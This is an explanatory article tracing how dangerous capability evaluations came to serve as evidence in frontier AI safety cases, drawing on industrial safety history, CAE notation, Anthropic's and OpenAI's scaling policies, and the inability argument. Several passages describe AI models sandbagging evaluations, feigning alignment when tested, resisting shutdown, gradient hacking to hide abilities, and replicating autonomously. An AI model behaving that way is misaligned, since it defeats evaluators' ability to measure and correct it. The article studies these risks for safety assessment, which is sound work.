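# How dangerous capability evaluations became evidence in AI safety cases

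## Background: capability evaluations and safety cases

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that would enable large-scale harm, such as finding exploitable flaws in the software that runs a power grid. A safety case is an organized argument that draws on evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a particular use. These evaluations are recent and focus on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Safety cases are decades older and come from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil.

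In 2023, researchers proposed that AI developers use evaluation results to guide their decisions about training and releasing models. From 2024, others treated such results as evidence in safety cases, typically for an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe even without safeguards because it lacks the ability to cause the harm in question.

### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluation starts from a threat model (called a "risk model" in some papers), which describes who could cause harm, by what means and against what target. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, give the example of a technical person with no security expertise who uses an AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The danger is uplift, meaning that the model might help this person perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. There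 are many threat models, so Goemans and colleagues advise evaluators to cover at least those that require the least sophisticated abilities. If a model cannot help with these, it probably cannot help with harder ones either.

Nobody can test such a threat model directly, since that would mean attacking real infrastructure. Evaluators instead choose a proxy task, a safe and measurable task that stands in for the dangerous one. For hacking, a common choice is the capture-the-flag challenge. Evaluators hide a random string of characters, the "flag", in a target computer system, and the model has to use hacking skills to find it. Grading is quick and automatic because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. The proxy is useful only to the extent that success at the challenge correlates with success at the real attack.

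Evaluators next try to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. A model that fails when simply asked to do something may succeed with a better prompt, with tools such as a web browser, or with scaffolding, which is software that lets the model work through many steps and act on what it finds. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the task. How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat model, because a government's hackers would put in far more effort than an amateur. Under the most demanding standard that Goemans and colleagues describe, evaluators use a set of practice tasks to keep revising the prompts, scaffolding and training until they see no more spurious failures and further work yields little improvement. A result below the model's true ability is called underelicitation, whatever the cause. The usual suspected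 cause is too little effort by the evaluators. When the model deliberately underperforms, the term is sandbagging.

The evaluators then run the tasks and record a score. They can let the model work alone, give it occasional hints, or run a human uplift study, in which people attempt the tasks with the model's help. An uplift study gives direct evidence on whether the model lowers the skill an attacker needs, but it is expensive and hard to do well. Automated tests address the risk that an attacker could build an autonomous agent from the model that is more capable than the attacker would be by chatting with the model.

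A score means little without something to compare it with. AI developers set capability thresholds in their policies, which are levels of ability that require further measures, and evaluators have to translate these levels into scores on their own tasks. The best way is to have people of known skill attempt the same tasks without the model. Suppose the threshold is the skill of a cybersecurity apprentice, and apprentices with only a search engine solve 15 of 40 challenges. If the model solves 11, it is below the threshold by four challenges. This gap between measured ability and the level judged dangerous is called the margin of safety. Whether it is large enough depends on how much ability the evaluators may have missed and how much users will improve the model's performance after release.

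### The four parts of a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

The scope of a safety case is the set of conditions under which it holds: which system it covers, who can use the system, for how long, and with what later changes. In a sketch for a hypothetical AI model, Buhl and colleagues assume that anyone with a free account can use the model online, and they allow for one year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding. If the gains exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

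The objectives define "safe enough". In the same sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. An objective can also be a comparison, such as a self-driving car being at least as safe as a human driver. Both kinds of objective concern outcomes, and so must the top-level claim, which is the statement about safety that the whole argument is meant to establish. "We tested the system with the best available techniques" cannot be the top-level claim because it describes a process. Buhl and colleagues expected early AI safety cases to use looser objectives, such as staying below a capability threshold, which are proxies for risk and do not measure it.

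The arguments explain why the evidence is sufficient reason to think the developer has met the objectives. The evidence can be almost anything observable, including test results, mathematical proofs, expert judgments and written emergency plans.

A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe until its developer shows otherwise. Missing evidence therefore counts against release, and it is not enough that nobody has found a problem. Typically the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a body such as a company's board or a regulator makes the decision. *Safety cases*, the guide used by inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British nuclear regulator, also calls for the operator to identify the weaknesses of its design and of the case itself, along with anything that could mitigate them.

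### Where safety cases come from

For most of industrial history, assuring safety meant following specific rules, usually written after an accident. Cullen (1996), a Scottish judge with long experience of disaster inquiries, contrasts this approach with a later one in his lecture *The Development of Safety Legislation*. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later a new law required every seam in a mine to have at least two shafts or outlets. In 1974 a badly designed modification failed at a chemical plant at Flixborough, and the explosion killed 28 people. In 1976 toxic chemicals escaped from a pesticide process at Seveso in Italy. The British regulations that followed in 1984 required manufacturers who used certain dangerous substances to submit a safety case showing that they had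 identified the major hazards and had adequate controls, but did not prescribe particular equipment. According to Cullen, the approach changed because major accidents tend to result from several factors coinciding. The same combination is unlikely to recur, so a rule written in response to one accident may do little to prevent another.

The nuclear industry had started earlier. A fire at the Windscale plutonium works in 1957 led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to NEI Magazine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the industry's formal introduction of safety cases to 1965. According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), the insistence on argument came in the 1970s, when "structured" safety cases began to require an explanation of how the design, checks and tests combine to make a system safe.

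The turning point offshore was the Piper Alpha disaster of July 6, 1988, which killed 167 people. The first of the 106 recommendations from Cullen's inquiry was a safety case for every installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Under regulations made in 1992, an installation could not lawfully begin operating until the regulator had accepted its case, and an operator who then departed from the procedures in its case could be prosecuted. This was stricter than the 1984 scheme for chemical plants, under which the regulator could demand improvements but did not formally approve cases. Allison (1995), who ran the regulator's offshore division, called the new regime "a radical shift" from the prescriptive one.

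The shift was only partial, as Cullen wanted a mixture and some detailed requirements survived, including one on where to place emergency shutdown valves on oil platforms. He conceded that specific rules make duties clear and breaches easy to detect. But they also go out of date, fail to cover every contingency and can weaken an operator's sense of responsibility.

Safety cases are widely used, but it is uncertain how well they work. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way, and that critics think they can create false assurance. Even the nuclear industry, with some sixty years of practice, has had trouble with them. The nuclear regulator ONR announced a simpler guide in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) and said it wanted to help operators return their cases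 to practical use, rather than write them mainly to satisfy the regulatory process.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case can run to many volumes, so reviewers need a way to see how its parts support one another. One widely used notation is Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), from the British safety consultancy Adelard. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a claim is a statement that someone can judge true or false, an argument describes the approach taken to support it, and evidence is a reference to something like a test report. The result is a tree that runs from the top-level claim down to the evidence. The main alternative, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), uses a similar tree of goals, strategies and solutions, with separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications.

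The owner of a bridge might want to claim that it is safe for traffic, which is too vague for any test to settle. So the owner makes the claim more precise by stating that, for the next ten years, the bridge will carry trucks of up to 20 tonnes, one at a time, without damage. Adelard's engineers call this step concretion. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) lists it as one of five standard steps, or "blocks", along with decomposition, substitution, calculation or proof, and the incorporation of evidence.

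Decomposition breaks a claim into sub-claims. The bridge will carry the truck if the deck, the piers and the foundations all hold. This follows only if no other part of the bridge can fail first. That condition is a side-claim, a stated assumption that must be true for the step to be valid. If the deck rests on corroded steel bearings, for example, the bridge could fail even if all three sub-claims are true. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that authors often leave side-claims out of an outline to keep it short, though in a real case they would have to state and justify them.

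Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to check. The owner cannot observe ten years of future traffic on the deck, but can load it with 30 tonnes of concrete blocks for a day and measure whether it springs back. The owner then replaces the claim "the deck will carry 20-tonne trucks" with "the deck carried a 30-tonne test load without permanent bending", which the test record supports directly. The side-claim is that the blocks strain the deck at least as severely as years of moving trucks would. An engineer might well dispute that, since repeated loading causes fatigue, which a single heavy load does not reproduce.

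The load also has to be heavy enough that a sound deck would probably hold and an unsound one would probably fail. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that evidence must discriminate between a claim and its negation. They cite a measure from I. J. Good, the logarithm of P(e | c) / P(e | ¬c), where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true and P(e | ¬c) is its probability if c is false. If a sound deck would pass the 30-tonne test 99 times in 100 and an unsound one 10 times in 100, the ratio is 9.9 and its base-ten logarithm is about 1. If the owner had only driven a family car across, sound and unsound decks alike would almost always have held. The ratio would then be close to 1 and its logarithm close to 0, so the crossing would provide almost no evidence that the deck was sound. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend this as a way of thinking and do not expect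 engineers to put real numbers on it.

A defeater is a specific reason why some part of the argument may fail. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false: an inspector finds a crack running through a main girder. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, as when the gauge that measured the bending turns out to be faulty. An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence alone and attacks the inference from it. The fatigue objection is one of these, because the deck really did hold the blocks and may still not survive the trucks. (Bloomfield and Rushby make do with two types and count inadequate evidence as undercutting.)

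When someone raises a defeater, the bridge's owner can show by closer analysis that it is mistaken, or can change the bridge or the case to address it, perhaps by repairing the girder or lowering the weight limit to 12 tonnes. Bloomfield and Rushby want the case to record the search for defeaters and the answer to each one. Some doubt will always remain, and they ask the people responsible to know about it and accept it deliberately.

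### From a test result to a claim about safety

The steps of a capability evaluation fit this notation naturally. A list of threat models is a decomposition, and its side-claim is that the list leaves out nothing important. A proxy task is a substitution. For example, Goemans and colleagues replace the claim that a model is poor at finding vulnerabilities with the claim that it failed a set of vulnerability-finding challenges. This substitution assumes that the challenges and test conditions represent the real world.

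An evaluation report that says a model solved 11 of 40 challenges is correct if the model did so. But a reader cannot tell from the number whether the challenges resemble a power grid's software, whether better scaffolding would have raised the score to 20, or whether an attacker might take a route that nobody tested. Feakins and colleagues point out that aerospace engineers do not consider an aircraft safe simply because it did not crash during testing; they also rely on the design decisions that came before. A safety case has to explain why a test result makes the system safe enough, while an evaluation report can just record what happened in the test.

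## 2023: evaluation results as inputs to decisions

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to decide how to train, release and protect them. Twenty-one researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes wrote the paper. By "extreme" they meant harm such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a war between states. Developers already tested models for bias, truthfulness and offensive language, but very few tests covered abilities that could cause harm on this scale.

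The proposal separates dangerous capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which measure whether it is inclined to use its abilities harmfully, for example by pursuing goals nobody gave it or by resisting shutdown. Shevlane and colleagues list nine areas for capability evaluations to cover, including hacking, weapons acquisition, manipulation, long-term planning and self-proliferation (the ability to escape its environment and run copies of itself elsewhere). They expected alignment evaluations to be harder to build. A model's statement that it doesn't mind being shut down, for example, is little evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent shutdown.

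A model can cause extreme harm only if it is capable enough and is either misused or misaligned. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers assume misuse or misalignment, and treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would then be sufficient for extreme harm. To release such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance from alignment evaluations that the model will behave as intended.

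If we assume bad intentions, only a lack of ability could make a model harmless without safeguards. The later inability argument relies on this reasoning. Shevlane and colleagues did not make that argument, and they observed that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply an ability the model lacks, which complicates it. For example, a model that is bad at deceiving people could still help a skilled con artist with the technical part of a fraud. Failing a single capability test would therefore not show that a model is safe.

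### From results to decisions

Shevlane and colleagues describe a workflow in which the developer's staff, outside researchers with access to the model, and independent auditors run evaluations. The developer uses the results to write a risk assessment, which informs or even determines decisions about training, deployment, security and what to tell outsiders.

Before a large training run, the developer tests smaller or earlier models and tries to forecast how the new one will turn out. It then tests the new model at regular intervals during training. If the results are worrying enough, the developer should delay or pause the run while it looks for the cause, changes the training methods or settles for a weaker model. Before release, it makes a second assessment of whether to deploy the model and with what guardrails. It keeps testing after release because users find new applications and developers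 add new tools. A model that may have dangerous capabilities also needs stronger security against thieves, disloyal employees and the model's own actions.

This view of what evaluations are for spread quickly. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by topic and placed nine under "safety evaluations". It defined the category by its purpose, to inform decisions about mitigations and about whether a system is safe enough to deploy or keep training.

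Two parts of the workflow already come close to a safety case. One is gradual release, in which the developer increases a model's exposure to the outside world only as evidence of its safety accumulates. As in a safety case, missing evidence is a reason to wait. The other is a recommendation that developers share their risk assessments before deployment, so that auditors, researchers, regulators or the public can criticize them. Each assessment would contain the evaluation results and the developer's argument that deployment is safe given those results.

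Shevlane and colleagues do not say what form this justification should take. A developer could satisfy the recommendation with a table of scores and a paragraph asserting that the model is safe. A safety case reviewer would expect a top-level claim, the steps leading from the scores to that claim, and the assumptions behind each step. Shevlane and colleagues also do not say how much evidence each stage of release should require. They describe in detail how a developer should respond to a worrying result, but do not say when a reassuring result supports the claim that a model is safe.

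They do list qualities that a good set of evaluations should have. For instance, evaluators should uncover hidden capabilities and eventually be able to rule out that a model is only pretending to be safe. But these are goals for test designers, and a developer whose tests fell short of them could still report that its model had failed every dangerous task.

### Why a failed test proves less than a successful one

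A model that breaks into a test system once has shown that it can break into that system. A failure shows only that the model didn't succeed with the prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning the evaluators used, and the prompt may just have been poor. The model lacks the ability only if it fails with every setup that someone could realistically use. To conclude this from a failed test, evaluators have to assume that if any such setup worked, theirs would have worked too.

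Real tests are noisier than this, and Good's measure of evidence from the bridge example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose that after hurried elicitation, a model with the ability would succeed 30% of the time, while a model without it would almost always fail. A failure is then 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as likely if the model lacks the ability as if it has it. The base-ten logarithm of that ratio is 0.15, which is very weak evidence. If thorough elicitation raises a capable model's success rate to 95%, the ratio becomes 1/0.05, or 20, and its logarithm 1.3. The same score of zero is therefore much stronger evidence that a model lacks the ability when elicitation was thorough.

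A success is informative even after hurried elicitation. If a model with the ability would succeed in 30% of attempts, and a model without it would succeed by luck once in a thousand, a success is 300 times as likely from the model that has the ability. A success can still mislead, because the model may have memorized the solution from its training data or the task may be a poor proxy for the real danger. But evaluators can investigate a success by reading what the model did, whereas the records of a failure can't show whether a setup nobody has thought of would have worked.

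### Six limitations

Shevlane and colleagues list six limitations of model evaluation. Several are reasons a reassuring result could be wrong, and these reappeared in safety cases as assumptions for the developer to defend or defeaters for it to answer.

Testing can easily miss what Shevlane and colleagues call capability overhang, abilities that a model has but researchers have not yet discovered. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason step by step. Even a careful test before then would have underestimated the model. A safety case addresses this problem with a side-claim that elicitation was good enough and an allowance for later improvements, such as the one-year allowance in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. From late 2024, researchers tried to support the side-claim with evidence.

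Deceptive alignment is another property that is hard to detect. A model that can tell when it is being tested might deliberately behave as its evaluators hope. On a dangerous capability test, it would do this by underperforming on purpose, which is called sandbagging. An inability argument therefore has to assume that the model cannot or will not sandbag. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) addressed the wider problem of models that deceive their developers.

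Evaluators can also overlook a route to harm, especially since a highly capable model might find one that no human has thought of. This makes it hard to defend the side-claim that the list of threat models is complete, because the evidence for it is usually that a group of experts could think of no others.

Risk also depends on factors outside the model. A model might later gain access to more powerful tools, including other AI models, or society might prove less resilient than expected. The scope of a safety case can limit which tools a model has, but the case has to include an assumption about how resilient society is.

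Emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability in larger models, makes forecasts from smaller models less reliable. This is a serious problem for a developer deciding whether to begin a training run, but it matters less for a safety case about a finished model, which evaluators can test directly.

A side-claim cannot remove the last two limitations, which concern people and institutions. There were few outside auditors in 2023, and Shevlane and colleagues feared that developers would trust evaluations too much and release risky models as a result.

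Shevlane and colleagues also warn that if a developer trains a model to look safe on known tests, the tests stop indicating how risky it is. They compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, though it can also happen by accident when test questions end up online and then in the training data. A safety case would record it as an undercutting defeater, because the score is real but no longer supports the conclusion. They suggest keeping some tests private. They also advise caution about publishing elicitation techniques, which could help someone extract dangerous abilities from a similar model. But outside reviewers need to know what the evaluators tried before they can judge whether a model's failure on a test is evidence that it lacks the ability.

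### The tests of GPT-4 and Claude

When Shevlane and colleagues wrote, ARC Evals had already done early work of this kind, testing OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release. ARC Evals was then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center and is now a separate organization called METR. The threat model was an AI system that earns money, buys computing power, installs copies of itself and changes its approach when a plan fails, all without human help. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) call this autonomous replication and adaptation in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*.

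The evaluators built four agents by connecting the models to scaffolding that could run commands and, in most cases, browse the web. Each agent attempted each of 12 tasks once. The agents succeeded in 9 of these 48 attempts, all on four of the easier tasks. To measure ability rather than willingness, the evaluators overrode refusals. When a model wrote that it could not complete a task, they replaced that sentence with one agreeing to make a plan and let the model continue.

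Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks that they considered easier than replication in the real world, and were fairly confident that an agent capable of replicating would solve most or all of them. Agents that failed most of the tasks were therefore probably far from being able to replicate. But a high score on these easier tasks would have proved less, since an agent might solve all 12 and still be unable to survive on its own.

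Kinniment and colleagues thought their agents represented what someone could achieve with moderate effort and public techniques, and judged it highly unlikely that casual users without access to fine-tuning could come close to the threshold. In a safety case, the restriction to casual users without fine-tuning would be part of the scope, and the assumption that moderate effort was adequate would be a side-claim. The researchers stressed that the results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model", because others could build better agents from the same model through fine-tuning, better scaffolding or custom tools.

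The publicly released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than the early version that OpenAI had provided for testing before release. Kinniment and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's fine-tuning may have caused the improvement, although it was meant to make the model more helpful and harmless and had nothing to do with replication. The released version could also handle longer texts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

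When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had been ineffective at replicating itself in preliminary tests by ARC Evals. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgment would require fine-tuning the model and testing its final version, and that ARC Evals had been unable to do either. ARC Evals later tested the released version, still without fine-tuning. The negative result gave the public some information about GPT-4, but by OpenAI's own account it was too weak to show that the model couldn't replicate itself.

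Anthropic used the tests to place its model Claude 2 on the risk scale it published in September 2023. It cited the work with ARC Evals and its own biology tests as showing that "a model similar to Claude 2" was below the level that would require stricter safeguards. Anthropic did not explain why results from the similar model should also hold for Claude 2.

The scores are now only of historical interest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a later model that is also no longer new, scored 68% on a different set of 86 tasks related to self-replication, according to TakeOverBench's *RepliBench* page.

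### Thresholds that trigger a response

A worrying evaluation result is of little use if the developer decides only afterward what to do about it. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a kind of policy meant to prevent this, in which the developer says in advance what level of capability its current protections can handle and when it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up its models without better protections. METR expected widespread adoption of good policies to reduce the risk of catastrophe significantly, but did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough.

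Anthropic wrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) with advice from ARC Evals, and the policy took effect on September 19. It defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic put Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model reaches ASL-3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with resources such as search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to replicate on its own.

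Anthropic committed to test for these abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in technique. It wanted the tests to trigger early, leaving a sixfold buffer before the level of concern. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the tests should trigger at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at 99 units and finds nothing alarming. The next test comes at 396 units, past the trigger but still short of 600.

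The scheme depends on good elicitation. If the evaluators' methods are weak and the tests trigger only at 160 units, a model could pass at 159 and not be tested again until 636, when it is already dangerous. Anthropic also planned to test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, but it conceded that nobody could yet establish a true upper bound on what a generative model can do.

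Under the policy, evaluators should therefore use the best elicitation techniques they know of, including fine-tuning, and read the records of failed attempts to check whether the model failed for a trivial reason. On the autonomy tests, the model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten tries, and passing at least half of the tasks triggers the alarm. Anthropic reasoned that developers could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher without great difficulty. Ten tries are much more informative than one, but they are not conclusive. If each try has an independent 10% chance of success, the model will fail a single try 90% of the time and all ten tries about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

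Anthropic also limited what counts as having a capability. A model is at ASL-3 if it already has the dangerous capability or could gain it through further work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. This narrows the set E of setups that an inability claim has to cover. Without a limit, the claim would have to cover anything anyone could ever do with the model, and no amount of testing could support it.

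When a model reaches an evaluation's warning threshold, Anthropic may continue training only if it already has the security measures for the next level. Otherwise it must pause and investigate. If it finds that the test was too cautious, it can write a new one and update the policy before resuming. If the model is close to the next level, training stays paused until the measures are in place. If the model has already passed that level, Anthropic locks down access to it and considers deleting it. If Anthropic discovers that testing failed to draw out the full capabilities of a model already on the market, it stops offering the model to new customers and checks existing uses for serious risks.

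Releasing an ASL-3 model requires something closer to an argument for safety. World-class experts must spend at least many dozens of hours on each subject trying to get seriously dangerous help from the model with its safeguards in place, and fail. For ASL-4, which was still undefined, Anthropic guessed that it would need to make an "affirmative case" that its models would not autonomously undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe. It thought such evidence was generally impossible to produce in 2023.

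OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on December 18. It rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each model gets one rating without safeguards and another with them. OpenAI committed to deploy only models rated medium or lower with safeguards, and to continue developing only those rated high or lower. Models rated high without safeguards also require tighter security. To find the "worst known case", evaluators remove a model's safeguards and fine-tune it for the misuse they are testing. They repeat the tests whenever effective compute more than doubles.

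OpenAI included a sample scorecard with invented ratings and placeholders instead of numbers. Its entries show how much a low rating depends on negative results. In one, giving people with biology doctorates the model as well as a search engine does not improve the instructions they write for producing a biological agent. The scorecard sets no minimum for how many people must take part, or how skillfully they must use the model, before the lack of a difference can justify a low rating.

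Under the framework, OpenAI's Preparedness team runs the evaluations, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides, though the board can reverse its decision. In one example, the team finds that a new model's persuasion risk has risen to high and submits "a case with evidence from evaluations". The framework gives no comparable example of a case for leaving a model at low. Arguing that a model's risk is high is roughly the reverse of a safety case, which starts by presuming danger.

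Both companies have since revised these policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for risk reports and external review, and a later version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* focuses on high and critical capability thresholds. In the 2023 versions, a model that crossed a threshold triggered a detailed procedure, while one below it could proceed under existing safeguards. Neither company then required a written argument that the tests would have caught a dangerous model.

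## 2024: the inability argument

By early 2024, many people wanted AI developers to show that their systems were safe, but few had described what they should have to show. A bill before the California legislature, for example, called for a "positive safety determination" that ruled out hazardous capabilities. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) criticized such requirements as too vague and tried to spell out the assumptions behind them. It treated a low score on a dangerous capability evaluation as support for a claim that the developer has to defend.

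The developer has to show that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. "Unlikely" means that the estimated probability of a catastrophe during the deployment period is below an agreed limit, such as 0.1%.

### Four reasons to think a system is safe

Clymer and colleagues compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, so the diamond is safe even if nobody guards it. In a control argument, the robber is in jail. The system could cause harm if left free, but monitoring or other restrictions prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber does not steal. Likewise, an AI system might reliably behave as intended even when it could do harm. In a deference argument, the head of a security company vouches that the diamond is safe. AI advisers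 would play this role once their judgment of other systems' safety was at least as credible as that of human experts.

They expected developers to move through these arguments in roughly that order as AI systems became more powerful. In March 2024 they thought the inability argument still held, because evaluations strongly suggested that current systems could not develop biological weapons on their own or survive and replicate on the internet.

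The inability claim is that a system could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. It has to hold even if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), so that anyone can run it on their own servers without safeguards. Kinniment and colleagues' 2023 conclusion about GPT-4 was much narrower, covering only casual users who could not fine-tune the model.

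*Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* (2024), a post by the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), describes the inability argument as the one people implicitly make whenever they use capability evaluations to show that a system is safe. If so, developers were already relying on it in 2023, but without stating its assumptions.

### The five subclaims

The argument begins with a red team, a group of experts who act as attackers. They list strategies that people or AI systems could use to cause an unacceptable outcome, and design a proxy task for each. Clymer and colleagues divide the rest of the argument into five subclaims, and the conclusion follows only if all five are true.

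One subclaim is that a system that fails a proxy task could not carry out the corresponding dangerous strategy. In one example from Clymer and colleagues, the worry is that terrorists will ask a chatbot for instructions for a biological weapon, and the proxy might be correctly answering more than half of a set of questions on the subject. In another, the worry is a system that earns money and copies itself across the internet, and the proxy might be opening an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

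These examples show how hard the subclaim is to defend. A system could earn money without Mechanical Turk, and a chatbot that answers only 45% of the questions might correctly answer the ones that matter most to a terrorist. A developer could ask experts whether the task is a necessary step, or collect data on how well proxy results predict results on more realistic tasks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests a minimum standard for such predictions, an R² above 0.25 on new data. R² is the share of the variation in one set of results that another set predicts, so a proxy could meet this standard and leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained. That may be enough for research, but it only weakly supports a claim that failing the task rules out a catastrophe.

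Another option is to test a simpler skill that the strategy requires. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls this an indirect inability argument. A realistic test of whether a model can manipulate people needs human participants, but evaluators can also test whether the model can work out what people believe and want. If it can't, it presumably can't manipulate them very well. The developer then has to defend the assumption that manipulation requires this skill.

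If the proxy tasks don't correspond to the strategies, a developer can mistake a dangerous model for a safe one. The opposite error, a task so easy that harmless models succeed at it, is less serious because it only leads the developer to take unnecessary precautions or design a harder task.

The model must also fail the proxy tasks after fine-tuning. Red team members perform the tasks and train the model on records of what they did. Clymer and colleagues call this method, supervised fine-tuning, the gold standard for inability arguments. If the model still fails, that is strong evidence that it can't do the task, at least by the methods the red team demonstrated. Clymer and colleagues also recommend reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward, but failure after this training is weaker evidence. A model that never finds a solution earns no reward, so the training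 has nothing to strengthen.

If the model succeeds after fine-tuning, the inability argument fails for that strategy, unless the developer can show that the task was too easy. It makes little difference whether the training uncovered a hidden ability or taught the model a new one, since an attacker with the weights could train the model the same way.

A third requirement is that fine-tuning reliably brings out the model's ability to do the tasks. Clymer and colleagues list four ways it might not. The model might be able to solve a task by a method the demonstrations don't cover. For instance, the red team might demonstrate breaking into a system by reading its code closely, while the model could have done so by trying thousands of small variations on a known attack. The training process might also fail for technical reasons, or the demonstrations might be too few or too similar. Finally,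 a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training to hide what it can do, which is known as gradient hacking.

Using fine-tuning in this way was the least secure part of the argument in 2024. Clymer and colleagues wrote that the assumptions behind it were "currently not well understood" and called for research into when they hold.

The inability also has to last for the whole deployment period. A system that can't help build a biological weapon when it is released might keep learning during use and infer the missing steps after hundreds of conversations with biology professors. People can also deliberately modify a model. The developer can keep testing the model after release, or can forecast its abilities and show that they will stay well below the dangerous level. Such a forecast could use the relationship between computing power and performance.

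If this subclaim turns out to be false, a developer that has kept the weights secure can withdraw the model. Published weights can't be taken back, so further testing could reveal the problem but not solve it. The case for releasing a model's weights therefore has to rely on the forecast being right, even though the inability claim is supposed to cover such a release.

Finally, the red team has to be good enough at finding dangerous strategies. Clymer and colleagues accept that any red team will miss some, so they require only that it be "sufficiently competitive" with the people and AI systems that might cause harm. To support this, the developer would identify likely attackers, assess their resources and motivation, and test how well the AI system can plan, in case it could come up with its own strategy. Scaffolding is a particular concern because it has greatly improved what models can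 do, and a red team is unlikely to discover the best scaffolding for every task.

If the red team overlooks a strategy, no one designs a proxy task for it, and the model may be dangerous even if the other four subclaims are true. The people who wrote the safety case are unlikely to notice the gap. Clymer and colleagues cite Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" to focus reviewers on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a risk case against the AI system and that the regulator consider it alongside the developer's safety case, as a court hears both sides in a trial.

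### Combining the subclaims

Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could also put a probability on each claim and combine the probabilities with the rule P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B). If reviewers are 98% confident in each of the five subclaims, given that the ones before it are true, the probability that all five are true is 0.98^5, or about 90%.

The model may be harmless even if the argument fails. But suppose the argument has a 10% chance of failing and there is no risk when it holds. To keep the total risk below 0.1%, the chance of catastrophe when the argument fails must be no more than about 1% (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). A capability evaluation does not measure that chance, which depends on things like how many people want to cause a catastrophe and how well society is defended.

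The argument also applies only to a single AI system or a small group of them, while a developer may run millions of copies of a model. Clymer and colleagues point out that a large number of systems might together develop a weapon that none could develop alone. Fine-tuning a thousand systems to cooperate on a proxy task would be impractical, so they suggest that developers instead measure how the quality of the research changes as the number of systems increases from 10 to 100 to 1,000.

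### The margin of safety

A developer can make some of these doubts less important by showing that the model is far from dangerous. This requires a test that measures degrees of ability, because on a pass-or-fail test, a model that narrowly fails a difficult task and one that cannot start it would both score zero. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing parts of the dangerous task and easier versions of it. For example, four tasks of increasing difficulty might be finding a known flaw in a short program, exploiting it, breaking into a small practice network, and attacking a well-defended company. If a model can do only the first two, the margin of safety is the difference in difficulty between the second task and the fourth.

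A wide margin makes it easier to claim that the inability will last. But it doesn't protect against a strategy the red team overlooked, since a model could be far from carrying out a cyberattack but close to doing something nobody tested.

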